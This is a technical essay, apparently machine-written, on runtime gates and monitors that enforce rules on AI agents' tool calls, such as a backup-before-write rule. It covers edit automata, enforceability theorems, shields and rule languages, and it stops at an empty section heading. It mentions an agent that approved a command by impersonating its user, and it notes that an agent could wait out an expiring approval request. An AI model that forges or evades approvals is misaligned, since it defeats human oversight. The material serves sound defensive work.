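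The gate must use an algorithm, which rules out further safety properties, such as the rule that an agent may never start a program that runs forever. Every violation of this rule occurs at a definite action, starting the program, which the gate could refuse. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no gate can apply the rule correctly in all cases. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected the earlier theory on this point by showing that the class of rules in the original account is only an upper bound on what a monitor can enforce.

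The backup rule passes the test of Basin and colleagues if the gate can refuse every write by the agent. All the rule's shortest bad prefixes end with such a write, the gate can decide each case by looking up the file in the set of saved files, and an empty trace contains no write, so it cannot violate the rule. A time limit can be added in the same form as the login policy, so that the agent may write to a file only if the latest successful backup is less than ten minutes old. Permission to write can then expire as time passes, but the rule is broken only if the agent writes without permission.

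The division also explains why the rule should cover only the agent's writes. "No file ever changes without a backup" would also cover edits by a colleague or a scheduled job, which a gate in front of the agent can at best observe. Observing such events is still useful. If the storage company deletes old backups after a month, the gate cannot prevent the deletion, but it can return the file to UNSAVED and block the agent's next write. Similarly, Basin and colleagues describe a mechanism that cannot control administrators' changes to a user's permissions but can base later decisions on them.

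Khoury and Hallé refine the division by asking whether a monitor can also *insert* an action. They class sending an email as an action that a monitor can suppress but not insert, and a delay before processing a request as one it can insert but not suppress. Insertion matters for the backup rule when a gate makes a missing backup itself.

### Ray's theorem for irreversible tool calls

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the theory to agents that use tools. It is a preprint by a single author at Carnegie Mellon University, and its experiments do not test the two results discussed here, which are mathematical claims. Ray's gate decides on an action before it takes effect, and the effect is irreversible, as with a payment. The actions carry data with an unlimited number of possible values, such as file names and amounts of money, so the gate needs somewhere to store these values.

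Ray gives the gate a particular kind of memory. It has a fixed set of control states, a fixed number of registers that each hold one data value, and counters, including one for each key. A key could be the recipient of a payment or the name of a file. The gate also receives the answers to a fixed list of predicates, and the theorem assumes that these answers are correct. A *good prefix* is a finite trace that contains no bad prefix. The theorem is then:

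*A deterministic gate can enforce a nonempty rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory model can recognise its good prefixes.*

"Nonempty" means that at least one trace follows the rule. One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs an automaton recognising the good prefixes on the actions that take effect, and blocks any action that would lead to a bad state. This gate is sound because a trace can break a safety property only through a bad prefix, and the gate never lets one occur. It is transparent because every beginning of a rule-keeping trace is a good prefix, so the gate blocks nothing in that trace.

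For the other direction, suppose that a gate is sound and transparent for a rule that is not a safety property. Then some trace *x* breaks the rule but has no bad prefix, so for every *t*, there is a rule-keeping trace *z* that begins with the same *t* actions as *x*. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of *x* one by one. At step *t*, the gate has received the same input as it would for *z*, and transparency requires it to allow the action in *z*. A deterministic gate gives the same answer to the same input, so it also allows the action in *x*. The gate therefore allows all of *x*, which breaks the rule, and this contradicts the assumption that the gate is sound.

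Ray's proof has a gap at this last step. The paper defines soundness as the absence of a bad prefix in the trace that takes effect, and *x* has no bad prefix, so there is no contradiction. The argument works if soundness also requires every infinite trace that takes effect to follow the rule, which is the usual meaning. With this change the theorem seems right, and its link to safety agrees with Schneider's result.

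The memory condition follows because the gate can serve as a recogniser that reads a finite trace and rejects it at the first action the gate does not allow. A good prefix can be continued without breaking the rule, so transparency requires the gate to allow every action in it. If the trace contains a bad prefix, soundness requires the gate to block the action that completes it. The recogniser therefore accepts exactly the good prefixes, using only the gate's existing memory.

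For the backup rule, the gate can keep a counter for each file that is set to 1 after a successful backup and, under the strong reading, returns to 0 after a write. A sound and transparent gate then exists by the theorem, provided that `backup_ok(f)`, `write(f)` and `exists(f)` are always correct. This is a strong assumption, because a gate that mistakes an empty file for a backup satisfies the theorem's logic but still allows the data to be lost.

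Ray also shows that irreversibility limits which rules a gate can enforce. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property. Edit automata, which can hold actions back and release them later, enforce it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that has to decide on the payment at once cannot enforce the rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Letting the gate substitute another action or decide at random does not enlarge the class of rules it can enforce.

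### Checking the rules themselves

An enforceable rule may still be a bad rule. Suppose a rule has the gate block a write if the file is in SAVED and no backup of it has ever succeeded. These conditions can't both be true, so the gate will never block anything, and its log will look as if the agent had behaved perfectly. A useful checking tool would report that the rule can never block a write.

Ray proves that no tool can do this for every rule in a sufficiently expressive language. A language is expressive enough if its rules can increase two counters, decrease them and test whether they are zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, which are simple programs that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, choose the next instruction by whether a counter is zero, and halt. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

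For any machine, Ray builds a rule that simulates it. Each `tick` action makes the rule's automaton execute one instruction, and the halt instruction corresponds to the bad state, so the rule can fire if and only if the machine halts. No tool can always determine whether a rule can fire, because such a tool would solve the halting problem for these machines. Enforcing the rule is still easy, because the gate only has to execute one instruction per action rather than predict all possible runs in advance.

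Ordinary rules can use counters like these. For example, a team might allow deployment only when the number of changes without a backup and the number of open database sessions are both zero. By the theorem, no method works for all rules of this kind, but this particular rule may still be easy to analyse.

Ray also gives a restricted language in which the question is in PSPACE, meaning that an algorithm can answer it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule, though the running time may still grow exponentially. In this language, counters can only go up, rules compare them only with constants, and the part of a rule that deals with one key cannot refer to another key. These restrictions make the analysis possible because a counter's exact value no longer matters once it has passed the largest constant in the rule, and because a rule that can fire at all can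 fire in a run with a single key, since keys do not affect each other.

The language can express spending limits per recipient and rules such as "authenticate before access". It can also express the backup rule if each action names one file, because each key (here, a file) has its own small state, which can switch between SAVED and UNSAVED without a decreasing counter.

Basin and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a given rule is enforceable. For rules written as finite automata or in ordinary temporal logic, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Adding time limits to the logic raises the memory requirement to exponential. For rules written as pushdown automata, which have a stack as extra memory, the problem is undecidable. A rule that makes a system undo its actions in reverse order after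 a failure needs such a stack, but Basin and colleagues showed by hand that this rule is enforceable if failures are controllable.

In practice, a tool can try to find an answer and stop after a while. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, takes a policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state. It uses a language model to write a proof that the policy makes the bad state unreachable, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, rejects the proof if it is faulty. *Tether* can instead return a counterexample, a trace that reaches the bad state, if it finds one within a fixed search limit. The policy in its benchmark has 24 rules and many exceptions, and the paper argues that describing what must never happen can be simpler than writing such a policy correctly.

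For the backup rule, the bad state would be one where the agent has destroyed a file's old contents and no copy exists. If the rule mistakenly doesn't count deletion as a write, the search could return a trace of one step, `delete b`. The search can find this trace only if the model of the system includes deletion and its effect on the file.

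## What to do when a write has no backup: halt, block, back up first, or ask

A gate that detects a write without a backup still has to respond to it. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a web application from port 8080 to port 9090, and the number appears in two existing files. The agent proposes five actions:

1. back up `settings.yaml`
2. write `settings.yaml`
3. write `deploy.yaml`
4. run the tests
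5. read the test log

Action 3 breaks the backup rule, because `deploy.yaml` has no backup. The gate has four possible responses:

| Response | What takes effect | Port numbers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | 1, 2 | 9090 in `settings.yaml`, 8080 in `deploy.yaml` |
| Block the write | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 9090 in `settings.yaml`, 8080 in `deploy.yaml` |
| Back up first | 1, 2, a backup of `deploy.yaml`, 3, 4, 5 | 9090 in both |
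| Ask a person | 1, 2, then whatever follows from the answer | depends on the answer |

Halting, blocking and backing up first all preserve the old contents of `deploy.yaml`. But halting and blocking leave the application with two different port numbers, and after a block the tests run with this mismatch. In the table, the agent's later proposals are the same in every case, but a real agent may respond to a refusal by trying something else.

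### Monitors that edit the trace

Schneider's automata accept or reject a sequence of actions. In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker instead treated a monitor as a transformer, which takes in the actions a program wants to perform and outputs the actions that take effect. The revised version, *Edit Automata* by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), distinguishes four kinds:

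- A *truncation automaton* lets an action through or stops the program.
- A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single action and let the program continue.
- An *insertion automaton* can stop the program or add actions of its own.
- An *edit automaton* can do all of these things.

Halting is truncation, blocking is suppression, and backing up first is insertion. An edit automaton can also replace an action by dropping it and inserting another, for example by writing the new text to `deploy.yaml.new` instead of `deploy.yaml`.

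Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), reduced the edit automaton to two moves. It can output an action while the program's request keeps waiting, or it can remove the request and output nothing. To let an action through, it outputs the action and then removes the request. The following automaton enforces the strong reading of the backup rule for one existing file `f`, with letting through written as a single step:

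| State | Next request | Output | Next state | Does the request keep waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAVED | `write f` | `backup f` | SAVED | yes |
| SAVED | `write f` | `write f` | UNSAVED | no |
| either | `backup f` | `backup f` | SAVED | no |
| either | anything else | the same action | unchanged | no |

When the agent requests `write f` in UNSAVED, the automaton outputs `backup f` and moves to SAVED. The request is still waiting, so the automaton processes it again in SAVED and outputs `write f`. One requested write becomes `backup f; write f`, and two in a row become `backup f; write f; backup f; write f`. For the weak reading, the automaton stays in SAVED after a write. Weld and Etzioni's planner made the same repair, which they called "evade", but during planning.

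A rule that requires a backup before each write does not specify how to make a missing one. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, points out that anyone who writes a rule as an edit automaton must work out how to correct a violation as well as what counts as one. Blocking avoids this extra work. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, give a procedure that turns any formula in the safety part of their logic into a monitor that suppresses the offending actions, and they prove the procedure correct. Before the gate can insert a backup, someone must decide which command makes a usable copy of a file or database table, and the gate needs permission to run that command. Bauer and colleagues describe a similar obstacle, in which a monitor cannot insert a signed document because it lacks the signer's private key.

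### Soundness and transparency

Let *P*(*σ*) be true if the trace *σ* follows the rule, and let *G*(*σ*) be the trace that takes effect when the agent proposes *σ*. The definitions of Ligatti and colleagues then amount to this:

- *G* is sound if *P*(*G*(*σ*)) is true for every *σ*.
- *G* is transparent if, for every *σ* such that *P*(*σ*) is true, *G*(*σ*) ≅ *σ*.

The sign ≅ means "is equivalent to". The definition of equivalence depends on the system, and the strictest one requires the two traces to be identical.

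Halting, blocking and backing up first all pass both tests, provided inserted backups never fail. If the proposed trace follows the rule, it contains no offending write, so the gate leaves it unchanged. If it breaks the rule, all three responses produce a trace that follows it. Halting keeps only the part before the first offending write, blocking removes each offending write, and backing up first inserts a backup before each one.

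A gate that blocks everything passes the first test, soundness, but fails the second, because its output *G*(*σ*) is always the empty trace. Enforcement that only has to be sound is called *conservative*, and Ligatti and colleagues note that an automaton can conservatively enforce any property by outputting nothing.

Transparency applies only to traces that follow the rule, so it cannot rank different repairs of a trace that breaks it. Bauer and colleagues suggested using the *edit distance* between the proposed trace and the output, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. They compare averages over many traces. In the port example alone, halting has a distance of 3, and blocking and backing up first each have a distance of 1. Edit distance doesn't account for the agent's goal, so the last two score the same even though blocking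 leaves the user with a broken application and backing up first completes the task.

Whether a gate is transparent also depends on the choice of equivalence. A simpler gate might back up before every write without checking whether a backup exists, turning `backup f; write f` into `backup f; backup f; write f`. Ligatti and colleagues allow an equivalence to disregard repetitions that have no further effect, such as closing a file twice. If a second backup of an unchanged file counts as such a repetition, the simpler gate is transparent too. However, the equivalence cannot disregard backups altogether, because it would then equate `backup f; write f` with `write f`, and their definition forbids equating a trace that follows the rule with one that breaks it.

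### When the inserted backup fails

The edit automaton for the backup rule moves to SAVED as soon as it outputs `backup f`. If the disk is full, the copy fails, but the automaton still outputs `write f`. It cannot distinguish a requested backup from a successful one because its model includes actions but not their results.

Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, and Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, proposed a model in which every action returns a result. A *mandatory results automaton* sits between the program and the system that executes its actions. It receives actions from the program and results from the system, and it responds to each by sending an action to the system or a result to the program. Its transition function is

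*δ* : *Q* × *E* → *Q* × *E*

where *Q* is the set of states and *E* the set of events, which are actions and results. From the current state and the event that has just arrived, *δ* gives the next state and the event to send.

For a write to an existing file that starts in UNSAVED, the backup gate needs these transitions:

| State | Event that arrives | Event the gate sends | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
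| UNSAVED | `write f` from the agent | `backup f` to the system | COPYING |
| COPYING | success from the system | `write f` to the system | WRITING |
| COPYING | failure from the system | an error to the agent | UNSAVED |
| WRITING | any result from the system | the same result to the agent | UNSAVED |

In the COPYING state, the gate must store the text of the write to send later. In the WRITING state, the gate returns to UNSAVED even if the write fails, because a failed write still counts as a write.

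A gate that backs up files before a write also has to be able to block the write, because the backup can fail. Suppose an agent requests a write to `deploy.yaml` when the disk is full. The gate tries to back up the file, but the command fails with "no space left on device". The gate then blocks the write and sends the agent an error such as "write refused: backup failed", leaving `deploy.yaml` unchanged.

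When a backup fails because the disk is full, the agent may be unable to free space itself. Deleting a file counts as a write, so the gate first tries to back up that file, and this backup fails too. The agent can still delete a file that already has a fresh backup. If there isn't one, somebody else has to free some space. The owner should keep backups on another disk to avoid this.

This kind of automaton can also change a result before the program receives it. In an example by Ligatti and Reddy, it removes hidden files from a directory listing. A backup gate could add the backup's location to the result of a successful write, which would help an agent undo its edit later if needed.

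Reddy's thesis shows that monitors of this kind enforce more than safety properties, including some liveness properties. This is consistent with the limits on what a gate can enforce, because rules in this model can also cover what the monitor sends. For example, a rule may require the gate to answer every failed backup with an error to the agent. When a failure arrives, the trace violates this rule until the gate sends the error as its next event. The gate can satisfy the rule because it controls that event, but it cannot guarantee that the system will ever return a result.

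### Holding actions back

An edit automaton can hold back a requested action, make it appear to the program that the action has happened, and output it later. This lets it enforce Ray's rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, which a gate that decides on each request immediately cannot do. The automaton outputs nothing when the program requests `pay`, then outputs `pay; confirm` when the program requests `confirm`.

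Holding back a payment has two limitations that the short example doesn't show. To avoid changing a trace that obeys the rule, the automaton must keep its actions in order, so it also has to hold everything the program does between payment and confirmation. The confirmation must also be able to arrive while the payment waits. This works for a manager's approval but not for a bank's receipt, which the bank issues only after receiving the payment. Ligatti and colleagues describe a similar limitation with email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message and then wait for the reply.

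Whether the automaton can enforce the rule also depends on the rule's wording. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and payments overlap: `pay 1; pay 2; confirm 1; pay 3; confirm 2; pay 4; confirm 3`, and so on forever. Every payment is eventually confirmed, so the infinite trace follows the rule. But after the first action there is always at least one unconfirmed payment, so the automaton can never safely release the actions it holds. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata cannot enforce a rule of this form, using the example of opening and closing several resources. Ray's version avoids the problem if one `confirm` can cover all earlier payments.

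Delaying an agent's writes is usually worse than delaying payments. Suppose an owner wants tests to pass after every edit, so the gate holds the write to `deploy.yaml` until they pass. The agent receives a false report that the write succeeded and runs the tests, which fail on port 8080 because they read the old file from disk. The agent may then start changing correct code.

A language-model agent receives the result of one tool call before it chooses the next. For interactive programs like this, Ligatti and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, *precise enforcement*, under which the monitor must output each action of a trace that obeys the rules before it processes the next one. This removes the advantage of holding actions back. Bauer and colleagues proved that if the program may perform any actions in any order, even edit automata can precisely enforce only safety properties. Mandatory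 results automata are similarly restricted because they must respond to each event as it arrives. Ligatti and Reddy therefore place them between truncation automata and edit automata in power.

A gate can hold writes back without misleading the agent if the agent works on a separate copy of the whole system. The tests then run on the new text, and the owner merges the copy when they pass. Ligatti and colleagues mention virtual machines as a way to do this. Working on a copy also prevents the half-finished port change, because both edits reach the real files together or not at all. It does not work for emails and payments, which have to leave the copy to have any effect.

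### Asking a person

An example by Ligatti and Reddy also shows how a gate can ask for approval. When a program requests a shutdown, their automaton opens a confirmation window instead and receives the user's answer as it would any other result. If the user clicks "OK", the automaton sends the shutdown command to the system, and if the user clicks "cancel", it returns an empty result to the program.

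For the backup rule, it matters which answers the gate offers. If the person can only choose between refusing the write and making a backup first, the resulting trace follows the rule either way. If the person can also allow the write without a backup, the gate is no longer sound for the original rule. The owner may still want this option, for instance for a 400-gigabyte log file that nobody needs, but then the rule should include it:

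`write(f) ∧ exists(f) → saved(f) ∨ approved(f)`

Here `saved(f)` is the value just before the write, and `approved(f)` is true only for the write that the person approved. If the approval covered all later writes to the file, one careless click would switch the rule off for that file for the rest of the run. Ray does not prove a separate theorem about asking a person, and treats asking like substitution only if the person's decisions never lead to a violation.

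Runtime Guard, an open-source tool that checks agents' actions, shows several of these responses in a sample log on its website. The tool blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. It holds a forced `git push`, which can overwrite shared code history, for a person's approval, and the request expires after ten minutes. It allows a write to `README.md` after making a backup. The log illustrates the design but is not evidence of how well it works. An expired request should count as a refusal, because otherwise an agent working overnight could act without approval just by waiting.

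The website also displays remarks from agents' logs, without context, including "I approved a command by impersonating you". If an agent can reach the file or web page where approvals arrive, it can approve its own writes, so the user's answer has to come through a channel that the agent cannot use.

People also answer slowly, and they become less careful after many requests. Asking therefore works better as a fallback when a backup fails or is impractical than as the default for every write without one.

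### Shields for learned policies

Shields in reinforcement learning apply the same idea to a learned policy, the part of a program that chooses each action based on the current situation. In automata terms, a post-shield combines suppression with insertion, while a pre-shield only suppresses. A shield differs from the backup gate mainly in how far ahead it has to plan.

A gate can wait until the agent proposes a write that has no backup, because it can always refuse the write, and refusing always keeps the backup rule. Waiting that long may not work for a robot approaching a wall, which may have no safe action left by the time its next step would break the rule. Könighofer and colleagues describe how a shield avoids this problem. Its designers supply a rule in temporal logic and a model of the environment, and a program uses them to construct a game that treats the environment as an opponent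 trying to force a violation. The shield allows every action after which the agent can still avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.

A full disk is one case where a backup gate could use this foresight. The gate cannot make a copy because it allowed an earlier write that used up the last free space. A shield with a model of the disk would have refused that write or kept enough space in reserve for the next backup. To do this, the shield would need the size of the next file, or at least a safe upper limit.

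Some environments are too uncertain to guarantee that an agent will keep a rule. A *probabilistic shield* calculates the probability that each action will keep the rule and blocks actions below a threshold. The survey reports that one group computed shields for 31 Atari games with 43 safety properties, looking only a limited number of steps ahead, and obtained the safest agents then available for those games. Another group analysed the next few steps while the agent was running, because storing a verdict for every situation in a large environment takes too much time and memory. This analysis has no fixed time limit, so it suits agents that can wait, such as those that edit files.

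### Several gates at once

Owners usually have more than one rule, and halting monitors are easy to combine because the agent stops if any of them would stop it. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) shows more generally that if no gate rewrites an action, the order of the gates doesn't affect the combined verdict, and adding another gate never makes that verdict more permissive.

Gates that rewrite actions are harder to combine. Suppose an agent's folder has a 100-megabyte quota that also covers backups. The folder holds 90 megabytes, including an 8-megabyte file, `data.csv`, that has no backup. The agent proposes to replace the file's contents with 12 megabytes of new data.

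If the quota gate checks the request first, it calculates 90 + 4 = 94 megabytes and allows the write. The backup gate then adds an 8-megabyte backup. After both actions, the folder holds 102 megabytes, which exceeds the quota, although each gate correctly applied its rule to the action it received.

If the backup gate runs first, it turns the write into `backup data.csv; write data.csv`, and the quota gate then checks these actions one at a time. The quota gate allows the backup, which brings the total to 98 megabytes, and blocks the write, which would bring it to 102. Both rules hold, but the agent has made no progress and now has 2 megabytes of free space instead of 10.

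A better method is to check the whole rewritten sequence before any of it runs. The quota gate then finds that the backup and the write would together exceed the limit and refuses both, leaving 10 megabytes free. This method follows a protocol proposed by Besanson, in which one gate makes its change, the software recalculates everything that depends on the change, and then every gate checks the final version. The protocol guarantees that the executed action satisfies every gate if, among other assumptions, the number of rewrites is limited and the gates' stored data doesn't change between the last check and execution. The assumption about stored data can fail if another program is filling the same folder, because the quota gate's calculation may be out of date when the write begins.

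A second gate that rewrites actions can undo the backup gate's protection. Suppose the quota gate makes room by deleting the oldest backup, which is a copy of `report.txt`. If the backup gate still has `report.txt` in SAVED, it lets the agent's next write to that file through even though no backup exists. If the agent has already overwritten the file, deleting the backup loses the old contents. The quota gate's deletions therefore have to pass through the backup gate too, or at least update its records.

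Besanson's example is an agent that orders stock. One gate replaces a corrupted unit price with a reliable one, and another reduces the quantity until the order fits the budget. If the budget gate acts first, it uses the wrong price, and the order may exceed the budget once the price is corrected. In a computer check of 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, the sequence of the gates changed the result in 86. Besanson chose the combinations and used no language model, so the check shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

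Some of these conflicts can be found before anyone installs the gates. In *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017) combined models of Android apps, the phone's resources and several edit automata, and used a verification tool to search for broken rules and deadlocks. Some of the 25 automata they examined interfered with each other. For example, one released the media player when the user left an app, and another stopped playback at the same moment. Each worked alone, but the command to stop playback failed if the player had already been released.

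In the Android case, stopping the player before releasing it resolves the conflict. But reordering the two gates does not help with the new `data.csv`, because the old copy and the new contents do not fit in storage together. The owner has to change one of the rules, for instance by giving backups their own storage with a separate limit.

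## Rule languages for language-model agents, and what their tests show

A gate can apply a rule only if someone has written it in a form that a program can evaluate. Since 2025, researchers have built several languages for writing such rules, along with software that applies the rules to an agent's tool calls. Most of these languages can express "A before B", but they differ in how much more they can express about earlier events, which affects whether they can express the backup rule.

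### From a written rule to a verdict

Suppose the agent that is moving a web application to port 9090 has backed up and edited `settings.yaml`. It now proposes a call to `write_file` with the path `deploy.yaml`. A typical gate handles the call like this:

1. The software around the agent extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's output and passes them to the gate before running anything.
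2. The gate collects the facts that the rule depends on. Its stored history contains a backup of `settings.yaml` and a write to it, and a lookup on disk shows that `deploy.yaml` exists.
3. The gate evaluates the rule. The file exists and has no backup, so the write would break the rule.
4. The gate returns its verdict. The software does not run the tool, and the model receives an error message instead of a result.

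If the agent then requests a backup of `deploy.yaml`, the gate allows it, the software runs it, and the gate adds the call and its result to the history. When the agent proposes the write again, the write satisfies the rule.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits this work between two functions, one that returns a verdict without changing the history and one that records the result after the call finishes. A gate that updates its history only when a call ends may let a second write through while the first one hangs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore records an allowed call before the tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

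Systems can check an agent's actions at different points. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) attaches its check to LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, by intercepting the function that runs each step of the agent's loop. Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) can intervene while the model is still generating a call. With an open-weight model, which the user runs directly, it can discard only the tokens, or small pieces of text, that make up a rule-breaking call and generate a different call. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities this needs, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on customer-service tasks for a shop, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The agent broke no rules with either method, but it completed 42.1% of the tasks when Agent-C discarded tokens and 36.5% when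 Agent-C sent the prompt again.

### The backup rule in three languages

In the examples below, `write_file` and `backup` stand for whatever tools the agent has, and a successful backup returns "ok".

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The gate responds if all the conditions are true when the trigger occurs:

```
rule @backup_before_write
trigger write_file
check
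    target_exists
    !backup_is_fresh
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Each condition is the name of a Python function that receives the user's instruction and the trajectory so far. The function `backup_is_fresh` can implement either reading of the backup rule, but someone reading the rule can't tell which. Li and colleagues write that AgentSpec lacks the memory for rules that span earlier events. That claim seems too strong, since AgentSpec's functions receive the trajectory, but the language has no built-in support for such rules.

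AgentSpec has four responses. `stop` ends the run, `user_inspection` refers the decision to a person, and `llm_self_examine` reports the violation to the model so that it can plan a different action. `invoke_action` runs a predefined action, which could be the missing backup. But in the semantics published by Wang and colleagues, the run then continues with the planned action without checking whether the inserted one succeeded, so `invoke_action` has the same weakness as the edit automaton when enforcing the backup rule.

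In Agent-C, the order of events is part of the language:

```
before(
  write_file(path=p1), state(exists(p1)) == true,
  b:backup(path=p2), p1 == p2 && output(b) == "ok"
)
```

The first line of arguments selects writes to existing files. The second line requires an earlier backup of the same path that returned "ok". The `state` construct looks up current facts through functions that the tools' developers supply, so the rule can easily exempt new files.

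This is the weak reading, because `before` requires only that the earlier call occurred at least once. Agent-C's other constructs can require a later call, require two calls in order, or apply a condition to single calls. No combination of them can express the strong reading through order alone. Consider two traces on one file, with the same arguments and results throughout:

- backup, write, backup, write
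- backup, write, write, backup, write

Only the upper trace follows the strong reading. But each construct compares at most two calls at a time, and every such comparison has the same result for both traces.

Agent-C can still check freshness from the file's contents. Suppose the backup tool returns a checksum, a short code computed from the text it copied. The last condition can then be `state(checksum(p1)) == output(b)`, which holds only if the file still has the contents that were backed up. Kamath and colleagues' retail rule has the same form, because it compares the current owner of an order with the output of an earlier call. The checksum also detects edits that someone else has made since the backup, which a count of the agent's own writes would miss.

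A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of calls as a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns. The symbol `.` means "then", `+` between two items means "or", `*` means "any number of times", and `+` after an item means "one or more times". The sign `||` lets two sequences interleave, and `@d` stores calls and their results in a variable called `d`:

```
(read_file + run_tests)*
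|| ((backup(path="deploy.yaml")@d)+ .
    write_file(path=PREDICATE(saved)))*

def saved(path):
    return path == "deploy.yaml" and d[-1].result == "ok"
```

The pattern requires a new backup before each write, which is the strong reading of the rule. Checking only the order would allow a write after a failed backup, so the function `saved` checks the latest result. The `+` after the backup lets the agent retry a failed backup. Each additional file needs its own branch, much as the rule earlier needed a separate automaton for each file.

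If nobody knows the file names in advance, a policy can contain a placeholder, `defer`, that a language model fills in during the run. For example, the agent could first search for files that contain "8080", and the model would then write the rest of the policy from the results. The policy then depends on text that an attacker may have written.

| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
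| Weak reading | in a Python function | `before` | backups first, then writes |
| Strong reading | in a Python function | by comparing contents | a repeated pattern for each file |
| Exemption for new files | in a Python function | `state` lookup | from an earlier call, such as a directory listing |
| Calls that no rule mentions | allowed | allowed | refused |

The last row reflects a difference in purpose. Sapien uses a model to write a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, and the policy must list everything the agent may do. The backup rule is the same for every task, so an owner would probably do better to enforce it with a separate gate than rely on a model to include it each time.

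### Solver queries and machine-checked proofs

A correct rule gives little protection if the program that evaluates it has a bug. One way to reduce this risk is to pass the decision to an SMT solver, a general-purpose program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Many people use and test such solvers, so an error is less likely than in a checker written for a single rule.

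Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into formulas, adds the proposed call, and uses the solver Z3 to determine whether any continuation of the trace could still follow the rules. If none could, the call would complete a bad prefix. For the write to `deploy.yaml`, the rule requires an earlier backup of that file. The formulas fix every earlier step, and none of them is such a backup, so the conditions contradict each other and Agent-C rejects the call.

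Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace follows the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace with that call added also follows them. The proof covers the algorithm and assumes that the solver's answers are correct, the lookup functions return correct data, and no other process changes the tools' data. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds the conditions satisfiable, so a solver timeout, set at two minutes in the tests, can cause a false block but not a miss.

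VIGIL, a monitor by Li and colleagues, also turns its decisions into solver queries. It converts tool calls into a finite list of typed events and each rule into a formula about those events. In one recorded run, an agent looked for moving objects in dashcam video. It estimated the camera's motion, used the estimate to compute the objects' outlines, and validated only the final output. A rule required the agent to validate the estimate before using it. The solver can return the facts that contradict each other, which lets VIGIL identify the call that used the unchecked estimate.

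Li and colleagues give their language a formal semantics, but they trust the solver and the component that records events, and they assume that this component records everything relevant. Computation inside a script produces no events, so VIGIL cannot check it.

LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, instead proves the evaluator itself correct. Its policies are Lean programs that can apply the operators `Previous`, `Once` and `Since` to the history. These correspond to `Y`, `P` and `S` in the formulas for the backup rule, and a policy can restrict them to events that concern the same resource. The strong reading of the rule can therefore be translated almost symbol for symbol, with one history per file.

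Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of the operators separately, in an existing Lean library for temporal logic. They then prove that, for every history, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the formula is true under that definition. The proof also covers the full decision to allow or refuse a call, including error handling. Lean checks these proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so they add no delay to individual calls.

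Error handling matters for rules that contain "not". If a gate's lookup of `deploy.yaml` fails and the program treats the failure as "the file does not exist", the exemption for new files would allow the write. LeanGuard keeps errors separate from false answers and refuses a call if any relevant part of the rule fails to evaluate.

The theorem covers the code that makes the decisions, so it is stronger than a proof about an algorithm on paper. Like Ray's theorem, it assumes that the recorded evidence matches the real state of the system. It also assumes that every call with consequences passes through the monitor.

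### Verifying a plan before enforcing it

A gate that checks one call at a time can leave a task half finished. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking a plan before the agent uses any tool. A language model writes the plan as a graph whose branches depend on the results of calls. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that every call satisfies its tool's requirements, that the plan always has a next step until it ends, and that every path through it follows the rules.

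Suppose a plan backs up `deploy.yaml` and then writes to it without checking that the backup succeeded. The verifier would reject the plan because one path leads from a failed backup to the write. The model can then fix the plan by adding a branch that stops if the backup fails.

He and colleagues describe such an error in a plan for an airline agent. The plan looked up a reservation, checked that the customer had booked it within the past 24 hours, and cancelled it. The policy also required checking that the customer had not yet flown any part of the journey, so the verifier would reject the plan. Their formula for this rule requires a successful check of the same reservation at some earlier step, so it has the form of the weak reading.

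If verification succeeds, every run that follows the plan obeys the rules, provided the tools behave as their contracts describe. This requires less than Weld and Etzioni's complete description of the world, but someone still has to write a correct contract for every tool. Soteria also checks the contracts during the run and aborts if a tool's result contradicts one.

The planner sometimes fails to produce a plan that passes every check, and the model that carries out the plan may depart from it. Soteria therefore also has a gate that compares each proposed call with the rules. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can look at the remaining steps of the plan for another way to proceed.

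Some developers fix an agent's possible steps in advance, as a workflow graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs from the code and checks every path through them against rules about the order of steps. Of its 18 example workflows, 55% broke a rule requiring a human approval step. The researchers constructed the examples themselves, so this figure does not show how common the fault is in practice.

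### What the tests measured

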